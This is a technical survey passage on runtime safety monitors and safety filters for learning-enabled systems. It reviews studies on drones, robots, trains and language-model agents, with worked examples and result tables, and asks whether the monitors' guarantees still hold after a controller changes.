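A broken assumption doesn't always matter. Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues, in *Confidence Monitoring and Composition for Dynamic Assurance of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, propose estimating a probability that each design assumption holds, then combining only those that matter at the moment. Their example is an underwater vehicle that follows a pipeline on the seabed and avoids obstacles. Engineers had verified it under six assumptions:

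- the vehicle started in a state that the verification covered
- it responds to commands as the model predicts
- its error in measuring the distance to an obstacle is bounded
- its errors in measuring the pipeline's distance and direction are bounded
- it never misses an obstacle
- it never reports an obstacle that isn't there

The first, second and fourth always matter. When the vehicle reports no obstacle, the only other assumption that matters is that it hasn't missed one. When it does report an obstacle, its distance measurement must be accurate and the obstacle must be real. (The printed formula swaps the last two assumptions, contrary to the explanation beside it.)

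Suppose the monitor assigns 95% confidence to each assumption. With no obstacle reported, four assumptions matter, and the probability that all of them hold is at least 1 − 4 × 0.05 = 80%. With an obstacle reported, five matter, and the probability is at least 75%. Multiplying the confidences would give slightly higher figures, but that is valid only if the assumptions are independent. They may not be, because murky water can cause several kinds of sonar error at once.

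The result is a lower bound on the probability that the mission is safe, provided the engineers have listed every relevant assumption and the individual confidences are accurate. Ruchkin and colleagues present this as a plan and report no test results. The computed confidence also covers only the period up to the present, so a current that starts five seconds from now doesn't lower it.

### Betting against a safety certificate

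Statistical tests can detect a problem with the model before the monitor sees a measurement that the model rules out. But repeating an ordinary test at every step would cause too many false alarms, just as a filter that checks enough unsafe proposals will eventually accept one.

*Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (Cao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) avoids this with a test whose result a monitor can check after every step. A *barrier certificate* is a function B that assigns a level of danger to each state. It is never negative, is at least 1 in every unsafe state, and must not rise on average from one step to the next. If these conditions hold, the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state from x(0) is at most B(x(0)). The condition on the average may fail if B is a neural network trained on samples, or if the disturbances change.

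The test works like a gambler who bets that B will rise. The gambler starts with a stake of M(0) = 1, and after each step

M(t+1) = M(t) × (1 + λ(t) × [B(x(t+1)) − B(x(t))])

where λ(t) is the size of the bet, chosen before the step. With λ = 5, a rise of 0.02 in B multiplies the stake by 1.1 and an equal fall multiplies it by 0.9. If the certificate is valid, no betting strategy makes money on average. A theorem called Ville's inequality then limits the probability that the stake ever reaches 1/α to α, however long the test runs. With α = 0.05, the monitor raises an alarm when the stake reaches 20.

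Each bet must be at most 1/B(x(t)) so that the stake can't become negative. Always betting this maximum makes the stake equal to B(x(t))/B(x(0)). If B starts at 0.1, the alarm would then sound only when B reached 2, although unsafe states begin at B = 1. Cao and colleagues instead base each bet on recent changes in B and bet nothing when B has been falling, which preserves the stake.

They also vary the alarm threshold over time. A "patient" version starts with a threshold of about 1,092 and lowers it to 20 by the end of the run, which prevents brief early fluctuations from triggering alarms. An "impatient" version starts at about 7.4 and rises to 20, which detects problems sooner but raises the limit on false alarms from 5% to 13.6%.

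### Experiments and detection delays

Cao and colleagues first tested two simulated systems with valid certificates, using 1,000 starting states and 1,000 runs of 400 steps from each. With a constant threshold, one system's highest false alarm rate from any starting state was 0.9%, and the other system had no alarms.

They then invalidated the second system's certificate by adding a disturbance from step 100 onwards. A third system had a learned certificate that was invalid from the start. They also tested a simulated robot arm controlled by a vision-language-action model, with faults such as rotated commands or a constant sideways force. The arm stopped and locked its joints when the alarm sounded.

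| System | Runs with an alarm | Unsafe runs without a stop | Unsafe runs with a stop at the alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added disturbance (patient) | 47.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Invalid learned certificate (patient) | 46.7% | 42.9% | 22.7% |
| Faulty robot arm (impatient) | 137 of 180 | 83 of 180 | 19 of 180 |

In the first row, the alarms were correct because the certificate had become invalid, but no run was in danger. In the second row, the test failed to prevent more than half of the unsafe runs. Evidence against the second row's certificate took about 300 steps to reach the threshold, so runs limited to 100 steps produced no alarms. In the first row, the evidence reached the threshold around step 300, about 200 steps after the disturbance began.

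The arm's results are much better, and none of its 30 fault-free runs raised an alarm. When an alarm came before the arm left its workspace, the median warning was 52 steps, or 2.6 seconds. But with some faults the arm left within 35 to 39 steps, before enough evidence had accumulated. The number of unsafe runs also depended on the threshold, with 40 for the constant version and 65 for the patient one. The impatient version's formal limit on false alarms was about 27%, because these tests used α = 0.1.

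The limit on false alarms applies to each run separately. An operator who wants at most a 5% chance of any false alarm in 100 flights could use α = 0.0005 for each flight, which raises the threshold from 20 to 2,000 and delays detection further.

The test also applies to only one closed loop. Whether B rises on average depends on the controller, so a new controller can invalidate the certificate even if the wind stays the same. A monitor can instead test the disturbance bound directly, without reference to the controller. Suppose designers claim that, whatever the history and current command, the next disturbance has at most a 1 in 2,000 chance of exceeding the bound. A betting test with λ = 10 multiplies its stake by 0.995 after each step within the bound and by about 11 after each violation. An alarm requires at least two violations, and two within the first 360 steps are enough.

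This test is valid under any controller and can be quick. If a change in the weather makes 10% of disturbances exceed the bound, the second violation comes after 20 steps on average. But 20 steps take 8 seconds, and the drone would cover 64 m in that time.

### Tightening the bound with a proof

A monitor can also use its measurements to change the bound. Feng and colleagues start with a loose engineering limit and tighten it as evidence accumulates. In one of their examples, a train must stop before a fixed point on a track whose gradient is unknown. Gravity changes the train's acceleration by f(x) at position x. The designers know that f never exceeds F and that it changes by at most k per metre.

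Each measurement of f contains random noise with a known normal distribution. A reading at x_i gives an upper limit on f(x) equal to the reading, plus k times the distance between x_i and x, plus an allowance for noise. Averaging n readings divides the noise allowance by √n, but including readings from further away increases the distance term.

Suppose the train travels at 30 m/s, its brakes can deliver 1.0 m/s², F is 0.5 m/s², and k is 0.0002 m/s² per metre. Under the engineering limit alone, the train needs 30²/(2 × 0.5) = 900 m to stop. It now takes 25 readings at an average distance of 50 m, with a noise standard deviation of 0.1 m/s² and an average value of 0.05 m/s². For a one-in-a-million chance of error, the noise allowance is 4.75 × 0.1/√25 = 0.095. The limit on f at the train's position is

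0.05 + 0.0002 × 50 + 0.095 = 0.155 m/s²

The gradient could steepen while the train brakes, but by no more than 0.0002 × 900 = 0.18 over the stopping distance already proved. The new limit for the whole manoeuvre is 0.335, so the train can stop in 30²/(2 × 0.665) = 677 m.

Every such calculation uses part of a fixed *safety budget*, the total probability of failure that the designers accept. When the budget runs out, the shield stops tightening its bounds but keeps the train safe using the current ones. Feng and colleagues prove that the probability of ever becoming unsafe is at most the initial budget, if the model, the noise distribution and the initial limits are correct.

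The theorem applies however the controller chooses its commands, but it restricts what the controller may know. The learned agent can help decide which readings to combine, based on where and when they were taken, but it must not see their values first. An agent that used only the most favourable of 25 readings could raise the risk of error from one in a million to 25 in a million. Readings also cannot be reused in a later control cycle under the shield's rules, because the first use may have influenced where the train went next. The theorem would not cover a controller with its own access to the same readings.

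In simulated tests with trains, a robot looking for a bridge at night, and an aircraft avoiding another, agents with either an adaptive shield or one with fixed bounds never crashed during training or testing. Unshielded agents crashed an average of 94 to 987 times during training, depending on the task. Adapting the bounds improved performance. In the train tasks, average scores were 5.5 to 5.8 with the fixed shield and 7.0 to 9.1 with the adaptive one. The robot found the bridge only with the adaptive shield, because the fixed one never let it use what it had seen. The simulations were designed to satisfy the shield's assumptions, so they don't show how often real tracks and sensors would satisfy them.

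### Letting the bound grow again

Feng and colleagues' method suits quantities that stay the same, such as the gradient at a given place. It only tightens bounds, except to allow for the train's movement along the track. If rain made the rails slippery, a braking limit that the shield had learned in dry weather would be wrong.

Lin, Peng and Bansal, in *One Filter to Deploy Them All*, built a filter for a four-legged robot whose bound can both shrink and grow. The filter treats the robot as a simple vehicle that follows commands for speed and turning. Anything that makes it move differently, such as a slippery floor or an inaccurate walking controller, counts as a disturbance. The filter estimates the bound in four steps:

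1. It predicts where the robot should be now from its position two seconds ago and the commands since then.
2. It divides the difference between the predicted and actual positions by two seconds to get an average disturbance.
3. It collects these averages over the last two seconds and discards the highest and lowest tenths.
4. It sets the bound to the mean of the rest plus two standard deviations.

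A neural network then combines this bound with a laser scan of the surroundings to estimate how close the robot is to an unavoidable collision. The filter changes the robot's commands when the estimate is too low, using conformal prediction to add a margin for the network's errors. Reachability theory guarantees safety if the network is accurate, the robot starts in a safe state, and the disturbances stay within the estimated bound. However, the four steps don't guarantee that the disturbances will stay within that bound.

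The filter worked with several controllers that it had not been trained on. These are the numbers of successful runs out of 100 in simulation, with varying friction and loads:

| Controller | No filter | Filter without the disturbance estimate | Complete filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned policy | 75 | 40 | 91 |
| Planner that avoids obstacles | 72 | 78 | 100 |
| Planner that ignores obstacles | 20 | 21 | 91 |

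Lin and colleagues tested five controllers on a real robot, running each ten times per condition. Without the filter, 19 of 50 runs succeeded on a normal floor, and 2 of 50 succeeded when an oil-soaked tarpaulin lay just before the first obstacle. With the filter, 47 of 50 succeeded on the normal floor and 40 of 50 with the tarpaulin. Of the ten filtered runs that failed with the tarpaulin in place, nine ended in collisions.

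Lin and colleagues acknowledge that disturbances can exceed the estimated bound, and that the robot may fail before the estimate adjusts to a change. Suppose the robot walks from a floor where it follows commands perfectly onto one where it slips sideways at a steady 0.5 m/s. The four steps give an estimated bound of only 0.18 m/s after one second, and the bound takes about 2.1 seconds to reach 0.5 m/s. At its top commanded speed of 2 m/s, the robot travels more than 4 m in that time.

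Shorter time windows would speed up the response but would also let more noise from the position estimate into the bound. Lin and colleagues report that the robot can stall in cluttered spaces if the bound is too large, and that they had to remove the margin for the network's errors to get it through narrow corridors.

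## Do monitors that learn from observed behaviour survive a change of controller?

A viability monitor can miss a coming violation because it has no information about whether the controller will brake. In 2020, Chou and colleagues, from the University of Colorado group that developed the earlier viability monitors, wrote that their previous approach "essentially ignores the controller" and counted this as a limitation. Their new monitor infers what a vehicle's controller is doing from how the vehicle moves, and bases its predictions on that.

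Monitors that learn from observed behaviour are easy to confuse with controller-oblivious monitors because they don't need access to the controller's code. But they rely on assumptions, drawn from observed motion, about how the controller will choose its future inputs, whereas a controller-oblivious monitor makes no such assumptions. A monitor that learns from behaviour addresses question A, whether this particular closed loop will stay safe, and changing the controller changes that loop.

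### Inferring the current input

Chou and colleagues model an aircraft that flies along an arc. Every 0.4 seconds the monitor receives the position and velocity, but not the turn rate, which the autopilot controls. It infers the turn rate by Bayesian updating:

1. The monitor keeps a list of possible turn rates, each with a probability.
2. For each turn rate, it calculates where the aircraft should be one step later.
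3. When the next measurement arrives, it multiplies each probability by how likely that measurement would be at that turn rate, then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1.
4. It gives the result a weight of 70% and spreads the other 30% evenly over all the turn rates, in case the autopilot has just started a new manoeuvre.

To predict a collision, the monitor adds up the probabilities of the turn rates whose reachable sets touch the obstacle. It raises an alarm if the total reaches 95%. The reachable sets allow the turn rate to change by at most 0.045 radians per second at each step. Computing them in flight would take too long, so Chou and colleagues computed 5,600 in advance and stored them in a table. With the table, a prediction takes about 0.1 seconds.

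The test used 200 replayed segments of the Talon flight, with imaginary obstacles, each 5 m square, on or beside the flight path. The figures are the shares of correct verdicts. Where two are given, the lower is for curved segments and the higher for straight ones.

| Prediction horizon | Obstacle on the path | 10 m away | 20 m away | 50 m away | 70 m away | 100 m away |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
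| 2 s | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 4 s | 100% | 1%, 0% | 42%, 66% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 6 s | 100% | 0% | 0% | 1%, 0% | 50% | 80%, 100% |

(At 10 and 50 m the first figure is higher because the curved segments did slightly better.) The monitor missed no collisions, but at six seconds it raised an alarm for nearly every obstacle within 50 m. By then the turn rate could have changed by more than 0.6 radians per second, which makes the reachable sets very wide.

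These results are for one autopilot, and they assume a limit on how fast that autopilot changes its turn rate. Suppose the aircraft has been flying straight at 15 m/s when a new autopilot puts it into a turn of 0.5 radians per second. Two seconds later it is 13.8 m to one side of its old course. The reachable set for straight flight extends only about 3 m to the side, and the other turn rates have a combined probability of at most 30%. The monitor would therefore raise no alarm about an obstacle 14 m to the side before the turn began. The next measurement would reveal the turn, but by then about a fifth of the time to the collision would have passed.

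A designer could instead base the limit on how fast the aircraft can physically roll into a turn. That limit would hold under any autopilot, but the sets would be wider and false alarms would start at shorter horizons.

### Inferring the goal

Recent motion doesn't reveal a turn that the controller has planned but not begun. In 2021, Yoon and Sankaranarayanan extended the method to infer where a robot is going, in *Predictive Runtime Monitoring for Mobile Robots using Logic-Based Bayesian Intent Inference*. They divide a map into cells and mark a few regions on it. Each hypothesis labels every region as one to visit or one to avoid, so five regions give 2⁵ = 32 hypotheses.

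For each hypothesis, the monitor calculates the cheapest route that satisfies it. It then assumes that the robot usually takes efficient routes:

P(robot moves to cell c) ∝ exp(−β × [cost of moving to c + cheapest remaining cost from c])

With β = 0 the robot moves at random, and with a very large β it always takes the lowest-cost route. Suppose β is 1 and the robot has two possible moves. It moves to a cell from which the total cost of reaching the airport is 5 and the total cost of reaching the lake is 6. For the other move, these costs are reversed. Observing the robot's move raises the probability that it is heading for the airport from 50% to 73%.

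After each update, the monitor spreads 30% of the probability evenly across all 32 hypotheses, in case the goal has changed. No goal can therefore start the next step with a probability above 71%. Spreading the probability limits how confident the monitor's predictions can be, but lets it respond quickly to a new goal.

Yoon and Sankaranarayanan tested the monitor on simulated robot routes and on 277 recorded segments of people walking around a room. Its predictions ten steps ahead were useful nearly 70% of the time, and it did about as well on people as on robots. But a prediction counted as correct if the monitor gave the robot's true cell a probability of at least 1%. Up to 100 cells can meet that condition at once, a quarter of the cells in their smallest map.

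The method can still work after a change of controller if the new controller also takes efficient routes to goals on the list. A learning controller may not take efficient routes or head for a listed goal. It might take a detour to collect data, and the monitor would treat the detour as evidence of a different goal. The monitor may also score routes differently from the controller, for example if the new controller avoids windy streets that aren't marked as windy on the map.

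### Extending the recent path

Henzinger and colleagues assume no goals and no plant model. Their monitor estimates velocity, acceleration and, if wanted, higher derivatives from the last few positions, then uses them to extend the path. With positions x₀ (now), x₋₁ and x₋₂, taken τ seconds apart, the estimates are

velocity = (x₀ − x₋₁)/τ

acceleration = (x₀ − 2x₋₁ + x₋₂)/τ²

and the predicted position after s seconds is

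x₀ + velocity × s + ½ × acceleration × s²

Suppose the example drone is braking at 2 m/s² and has just slowed to 8 m/s. With τ = 0.4 s, its last three positions are −7.04, −3.36 and 0 m. The formulas give a velocity of 8.4 m/s, an acceleration of −2 m/s², and a predicted position of 16.2 m after three seconds. If the drone keeps braking at the same rate, its true position will be 15 m. The prediction is 1.2 m too far because it uses the drone's average speed over the last step, which is higher than its current speed. A prediction from velocity alone would give 25.2 m.

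The paper's error bound has two parts. For a polynomial of degree l, the part due to the missing higher terms is

B/(l+1)! × s^(l+1)

where B limits the size of the next derivative of the motion during the period being predicted. The other part comes from errors in the estimated derivatives and shrinks as τ gets smaller. (The printed formula doesn't multiply this part by the prediction time. Its main terms allow only 0.4 m in the drone example, where the error is 1.2 m.)

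For a polynomial of degree 2, B limits how fast the acceleration changes, and doubling the prediction time multiplies the first part by eight. The monitor can't measure B because it depends on future motion, which the controller largely determines. If the autopilot switches from coasting to full braking, the acceleration jumps and no finite B exists. Many neural networks cause a milder form of this problem because they use ReLU units, which put kinks in the output, so the motion may not be smooth enough for the bound. The monitor still makes predictions in that case, but their error has no guaranteed limit.

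Henzinger and colleagues tested the monitor on a one-tenth-scale racing car with 70 controllers. Of these, 54 followed a planned path and 16 steered towards the largest gap, which made the car's motion jerkier. A state was unsafe if the car was within 0.5 m of the edge of the track. The true positive rate is the share of unsafe cases in which the monitor gave a warning, and the true negative rate is the share of safe cases in which it gave none.

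| Controllers | Horizon | True positive rate | True negative rate | True negative rate of time-to-collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Path-following | 0.5 s | 0.999 | 0.986 | 0.958 |
| Path-following | 1 s | 0.991 | 0.901 | 0.764 |
| Gap-seeking | 0.5 s | 0.993 | 0.946 | 0.982 |
| Gap-seeking | 1 s | 0.997 | 0.738 | 0.802 |

With the same type of car, the same polynomial monitor gave more false alarms when the controller was gap-seeking than when it was path-following. Gap-seeking controllers produced false alarms in 5.4% of safe cases at half a second and 26.2% at one second, compared with 1.4% and 9.9% for path-following controllers. With the jerkier gap-seeking controllers, the simple time-to-collision method gave fewer false alarms than the polynomial monitor at both horizons but missed many more violations. On a simulated F-16, whose motion is smoother, both methods caught every violation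 1.65 seconds ahead, and the true negative rate was 0.989 for the polynomial monitor and 0.86 for time-to-collision.

The monitor has no training data to become outdated. A few samples after a change of controller, all the positions it uses come from the new controller. But its accuracy may be quite different from then on, and tests run before the change would not show by how much.

### Calibrating on recorded runs

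Conformal prediction, the method used to set the spacecraft's recovery deadline, can give any predictor a stated coverage. With 1,000 recorded runs and a target coverage of 99%, the margin is the 991st smallest prediction error.

This works if the recorded runs and the new run are *exchangeable*, meaning that they were equally likely to occur in any order. The new error is then equally likely to take any of the 1,001 places in the ranking, so its chance of being among the lowest 991 is 991/1,001, or 99%. The argument needs no model of the plant, the predictor or the controller.

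Prediction errors at successive moments of one flight are not exchangeable, because a gust affects several in a row. Designers can avoid this problem by taking one error from each run, but that doesn't help when the controller changes, because runs under the old and new controllers come from different distributions.

Suppose a drone's predictor has an overall coverage of 99%. It flies in open air 95% of the time, where coverage is 99.9%, and near buildings for the other 5%, where coverage is 81.9%:

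0.95 × 99.9% + 0.05 × 81.9% = 99.0%

A new controller takes shorter routes and spends half its time near buildings:

0.5 × 99.9% + 0.5 × 81.9% = 90.9%

Predictions now fall outside the margin nine times as often, even though the predictor is as accurate in each place as before and the drone and the weather are unchanged. A controller that learns to save time could cause this change gradually, without anyone replacing it.

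The designer could calibrate the two places separately, so that coverage is 99% in each and therefore 99% for any mixture. This would take at least 99 independent predictions near buildings, or about 2,000 in all if only 5% are near buildings. Separate calibration would still fail if the new controller behaved differently near buildings. For example, a predictor that has learned that the drone always slows down there will make larger errors when a new controller does not slow it down.

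The same problem affects monitors that learn a model of the whole system. In *Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring*, Skurka, Junges and colleagues (2026) model the system as a finite number of states, some of which the monitor can't observe directly, and learn a range for each probability of moving from one state to another. The monitor uses the values within these ranges that give the highest risk. They prove that the resulting risk estimate is never too low if the true probabilities lie within the ranges.

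Suppose recorded runs show that a drone near the fence crosses it in 2 to 4% of steps. The monitor uses the 4% figure, which gives a 34% risk of crossing within ten steps. If a more aggressive controller raises the true rate to 10%, the risk is 65%. The designer could widen the ranges to cover everything a controller might do, but the monitor would then in effect answer question C.

### Adding a margin for the change

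If a designer knows how much the behaviour may change, they can set the margin to allow for it. *Robust Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification under Distribution Shift* (Zhao, Hoxha and colleagues, 2023) measures the change by a statistical distance, such as the total variation distance, which is the largest difference in any event's probability between two distributions. To keep the failure rate below δ when this distance is at most ε, the margin must cover a share 1 − δ + ε of the recorded errors, plus a small correction for the number of runs.

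The method stops working when ε reaches δ, because the margin would then have to cover every possible error. No finite sample can establish such a margin, so the method returns an infinite one. In the example of the drone near buildings, the designer wanted a failure rate of 1%, so ε would have to be below one percentage point. Coverage fell by 8.1 points, so ε is at least 8.1 points.

Zhao and colleagues demonstrate the method on a simulated F-16 that must stay above 60 ft. Noise in the recorded altitudes has a standard deviation of 3 ft, which rises to 3.5 ft in the test. They estimate ε as 0.142 and aim for 80% coverage, so the error margin must cover about 94% of recorded errors. When they applied the method directly to the predicted safety margin, it reached 80% coverage and ordinary conformal prediction did not.

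Small physical changes can use up the allowance. In Zhao and colleagues' other example, a robot arm picks up a box that starts at a random place in a 20 cm square, and the test shifts the square by 1 cm along each axis. The two squares overlap by 90.25%, so the total variation distance between the distributions of starting positions is almost 0.1. A designer who knew only this could not guarantee coverage above about 90%. The distance between the distributions of prediction errors may be smaller, and they estimate it by comparing 800 runs from before the change with 800 from after. But an engineer who has 800 runs with a new controller could recalibrate on those.

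Two years later, Zhao, Zhu and colleagues extended the method to groups of machines in *Distributionally Robust Predictive Runtime Verification under Spatio-Temporal Logic Specifications* (2025). Their example is a drone swarm in which one drone deliberately departs from the usual control strategy, so the behaviour changes because the controller does. They note that ε is often not known exactly in advance, and treat it as a setting that makes the monitor more or less cautious. The guarantee holds only for changes up to that setting, so the designer still has to judge whether a new controller will stay within it.

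### Adjusting the margin during operation

An alarm that sounds whenever behaviour looks unfamiliar can sound when the system is safe. In *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios*, Lin, Dutta and colleagues (2025) varied gravity and the pole's length and mass in a simulation of a cart balancing a pole. In many settings, the small neural network controlling the cart kept the pole up even though the motion was very unlike the training data.

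They therefore predict safety directly and use *adaptive conformal prediction*, which changes the margin as errors occur. At each step the margin covers a share 1 − δ(t) of past errors, and

δ(t+1) = δ(t) + γ × (δ − e(t))

where e(t) is 1 if the latest error exceeded the margin and 0 if it didn't. Lin, Dutta and colleagues set δ = 0.1 and γ = 0.005. Each miss lowers δ(t) by 0.0045, which widens the margin, and each success raises it by 0.0005. If δ(t) falls below zero, the margin becomes infinite and another miss is impossible until it recovers.

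So in T steps there can be at most 0.1T + 21 misses. This holds for any controller, any weather and any sequence of changes, so in one sense the guarantee survives a new controller. But it limits only the total number of misses. The first 23 predictions could all be misses, which at 0.4 seconds per step is more than nine seconds. After a long quiet period, δ(t) will have risen, and an even longer run of misses is possible. The average miss rate recovers if the system keeps running, but a drone may crash before that happens.

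Lin, Dutta and colleagues tested the monitor in two simulations. In one, a small car drives through narrow corridors, and its neural controller steers using 21 distance readings. In the other, a race car drives among other vehicles. The team kept the same controllers but changed how they drove by removing or distorting the distance readings, or by adding vehicles. *Recall* is the share of violations that the monitor predicted, and *precision* is the share of its alarms that were correct.

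| Method | Five readings missing: recall / precision | Noisy readings: recall / precision | Five other vehicles: recall / precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction with no margin | 0.48 / 1.00 | 0.79 / 0.97 | 0.82 / 0.71 |
| Ordinary conformal | 0.56 / 0.85 | 0.90 / 0.79 | 0.90 / 0.67 |
| Robust conformal | 0.45 / 0.87 | 0.63 / 0.87 | 0.77 / 0.71 |
| Adaptive conformal | 0.56 / 0.92 | 0.96 / 0.61 | 0.97 / 0.54 |
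| Adaptive conformal with retraining | 0.94 / 0.76 | 0.98 / 0.79 | 0.98 / 0.59 |

The robust method had no valid guarantee in any of these tests, because the estimated change was larger than the permitted failure rate of 0.1. (Its low recall is still puzzling, since with the same recorded errors its margin can't be narrower than the ordinary one.)

With five readings missing, the adaptive margin missed 44% of violations, as many as the ordinary margin, although its long-run coverage was within the theoretical limits. The share missed fell to 6% only when Lin, Dutta and colleagues also retrained the predictor on segments where it had made large errors. Their monitor keeps the old predictors and uses the one whose training data best match the current motion. This is probably the most useful remedy when a new controller drives in a new way, but it works only after the monitor has observed that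 driving and made large errors in predicting it.

### Adaptive margins in a safety filter

An adaptive margin can also determine when a backup controller takes over. *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai, 2026) uses a neural network that gives each state a safety value, which should be positive if the backup can keep the system safe. Before each command, the network predicts the resulting safety value. After the command, it calculates a new value from the latest camera image. If the prediction was too high, the filter then switches to the backup more readily.

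The paper calls the result a "soft safety guarantee". In the long run, the filter's lower limit on the next safety value is wrong in at most a chosen share of steps, such as 20%. But the limit and the safety value both come from the same network, so if the network rates a dangerous corner as safe both before and after the car enters it, the filter registers no error.

The 20% limit also applies to all steps together, including those under the backup. In one set of tests, the backup was in control for 424 of 1,000 steps. All 200 permitted errors could fall in the other 576, an error rate of 35% under the main controller. The paper also states the 20% limit for the main controller's steps alone, but that doesn't follow from its theorem.

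Its experiments show that even adding a filter changes the closed loop. In a simulated driving task, Huriot and colleagues trained the network on 2,000 runs of an unfiltered controller. With the filter in place, the car reached different states, and they observed that the safety values were wrong in some of them. These are averages over 25 runs of 1,000 steps:

| Method | Steps with a negative safety value | Steps under the backup | Goals reached |
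|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 287.2 | 0 | 5.92 |
| Filter with a fixed threshold | 140.1 | 435.0 | 1.16 |
| Adaptive filter, 20% error rate | 36.0 | 424.4 | 1.20 |
| Adaptive filter, 10% error rate | 19.9 | 463.4 | 0.80 |

The adaptive filter did much better than the fixed one with about the same use of the backup, though both made the car miss most of its goals. The second column counts what the network classified as unsafe, so it doesn't show how many collisions the filter prevented.

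Later work applies the same idea at other points in the calculation. *When World Models Lie* (2026) places a set of possible states around the state a learned model predicts, widens the set when the model has been wrong, and uses the lowest safety value in it. *Adaptive Safety Filtering for Frozen ACC Policies via Conformal Residual Calibration* (2026) tests adaptive margins on cruise-control policies that no longer learn. In one comparison, a filter designed for worst-case errors kept more episodes safe than the adaptive filter did, and some fixed margins were also competitive. The paper therefore claims no general advantage for adapting during operation.

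## Does the argument hold for AI systems that act through images, text or software?

The safety proof for the drone needs a rule for how the state changes, limits on the inputs and disturbances, a set of safe states, and a backup. None of these has to come from physics. Suppose an AI agent must get a shopping cart under $50 before checkout. It can remove one item per step, five steps remain, and the cart holds eight items at $12 each. Four items cost $48, so the agent must remove four. The cart is viable, and the agent can waste only one step. This holds whichever language model chooses the clicks, as long as prices stay fixed and every click registers.

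The argument carries over exactly here because the website's rules are known. Nobody can write down such rules for a bag of sweets in a robot's gripper, or for a driver listening to advice. Researchers have replaced the missing parts in different ways:

| What the proof needs | Robot with cameras | Language-model agent | Correcting text during generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| current state | a network's summary of the images | a network's summary of the text so far | the language model's internal numbers |
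| plant model | learned from recordings | a simulator, used in training | idealised equations |
| input limits | physical, as before | a list of actions or a maximum text length | none |
| disturbance set | missing, or estimated from recent errors | missing | errors in the correction itself |
| safe set | a classifier trained on labelled images | a measured outcome, such as a collision | a toxicity score below a threshold |
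| backup | learned | learned | calculated from the equations |

### Viability inside a learned world model

A *world model* is a neural network that predicts what will follow from an action. An encoder compresses the camera images into a list of numbers, the *latent state* z, and a second network predicts the next latent state z′. Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, calculate viability inside such a model:

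V(z) = min{ ℓ(z), max over actions of V(z′) }

The classifier's score ℓ(z) is negative if the images show a failure. A negative V(z) means that every course of action leads to failure, so this is question B with learned networks in place of f and S. *AnySafe*, a later design by Agrawal, Seo and colleagues (2025), lets the user specify the failure with an image while the robot is running.

The formula contains no disturbance set. If the world model gives several possible next states, the method averages their values. An action equally likely to lead to V = 3 or V = −1 has an average of 1 and passes, although half the time the robot would be unable to avoid failure. Nakamura and colleagues mention taking the worst of several samples as an alternative.

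The first test of the image-based filter used a simulated car, for which the states that still allow it to avoid an obstacle can be calculated exactly. Starting from 250 such states, the filter kept the car safe in 240 cases, and a learned filter that received the exact state kept it safe in 246.

In the next experiment, a robot arm lifted an open bag of Skittles. The world model learned from 1,300 recordings, including 150 in which the arm spilled sweets. A deliberately poor controller spilled some in 11 of 15 runs without the filter and in 4 of 15 with it. The filter also stopped a human operator from jerking the bag upwards, and it did not interfere with a good controller.

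The filter handled changes to the plant less well than changes to the controller. It still worked with Skittles bags of other colours but failed to prevent spills from two kinds of M&M's bag, which are stiffer. Nakamura and colleagues state that their implementation has no formal guarantee, because errors in the world model, the classifier and the calculated values can all affect its output.

A monitor that uses a world model is not necessarily controller-oblivious. *How Safe Will I Be Given What I Saw?* (Mao, Umasudhan and Ruchkin, 2025) describes a monitor that predicts future images for a robot with one particular controller and estimates the probability that the robot will stay safe, so it addresses question A.

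### When the world model is wrong

A world model can predict a recovery that would not happen. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) shows a case outside the training data in which the predicted robot jumps from the failure region to a safe place. A filter that relies on this prediction will overestimate how safe the robot is. The paper's remedy, like that of Eisele and colleagues, is to avoid states for which several predictors give different results.

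*When World Models Lie* shows this remedy failing on a simulated car that moves 1.5 times as fast as expected in a slippery zone. The predictors' disagreement stayed low until the car crashed. The adaptive filter of Huriot and colleagues also failed, because it compares a network's estimates only with one another. The filter proposed in *When World Models Lie* compares each prediction with the next image and uses the result to decide how wide a range of possible states to consider, so in effect it estimates a disturbance set while running.

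In 480 runs on a real robot arm, the researchers replayed recorded attempts to use a dustpan to throw a tomato into a bin. When the images reached the world model late, the new filter rescued twice as many failing throws as the best competing filter.

The paper's theorem guarantees much less than these results might suggest. It limits how often the prediction error exceeds the estimated radius. With the settings used on the real arm, the limit is 45% of steps in the long run and about 56% over a ten-second run, and it holds with a probability of at least 75%. The theorem also assumes that new runs resemble the calibration runs, but the filter's interventions can make them differ. Even an error within the radius doesn't guarantee safety, because the filter learned its safety values inside the same faulty world model.

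### When different states look the same

An accurate prediction is of little use if the encoder has discarded information needed to judge safety. Suppose an encoder records a drone's distance from the fence but not its speed. In the worst wind, a drone flying at 3 m/s needs 3 m to stop, and one flying at 8 m/s needs 21.3 m. If both are 20 m from the fence, only the slower one is sure to stop in time. Both have the same latent state, so a filter that receives only that state must treat them alike.

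Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026), in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, prove that no classifier can repair this loss. They also describe what a guarantee about the real plant would require. Lutkus and colleagues (2025) prove that such a filter needs a safety margin proportional to the world model's prediction error. An earlier paper by Mootz adds a second margin for the states that the encoder merges. In the drone example, this second margin is 18.3 m, because the slow drone has 17 m to spare and the fast one is 1.3 m short. Calculating either margin requires the true states, which designers of camera-controlled robots usually don't have.

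Mootz and colleagues tested three encoders in a simulated maze where a ball had to avoid a block visible only in the images. They made 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the block's position, so that the same push was safe in one and unsafe in the other. They used conformal calibration to set each filter to accept about 2% of unsafe actions.

| Encoder | Scene pairs told apart | Unsafe actions accepted | Unsafe actions accepted when the block was the danger | Safe actions refused |
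|---|---|---|---|---|
| World model's own | 0% | 1.8% | 15.3% | 30.2% |
| World model's, also trained on safety labels | 10% | 2.1% | 11.6% | 31.8% |
| Separate, trained only on safety labels | 86% | 2.1% | 2.9% | 16.1% |

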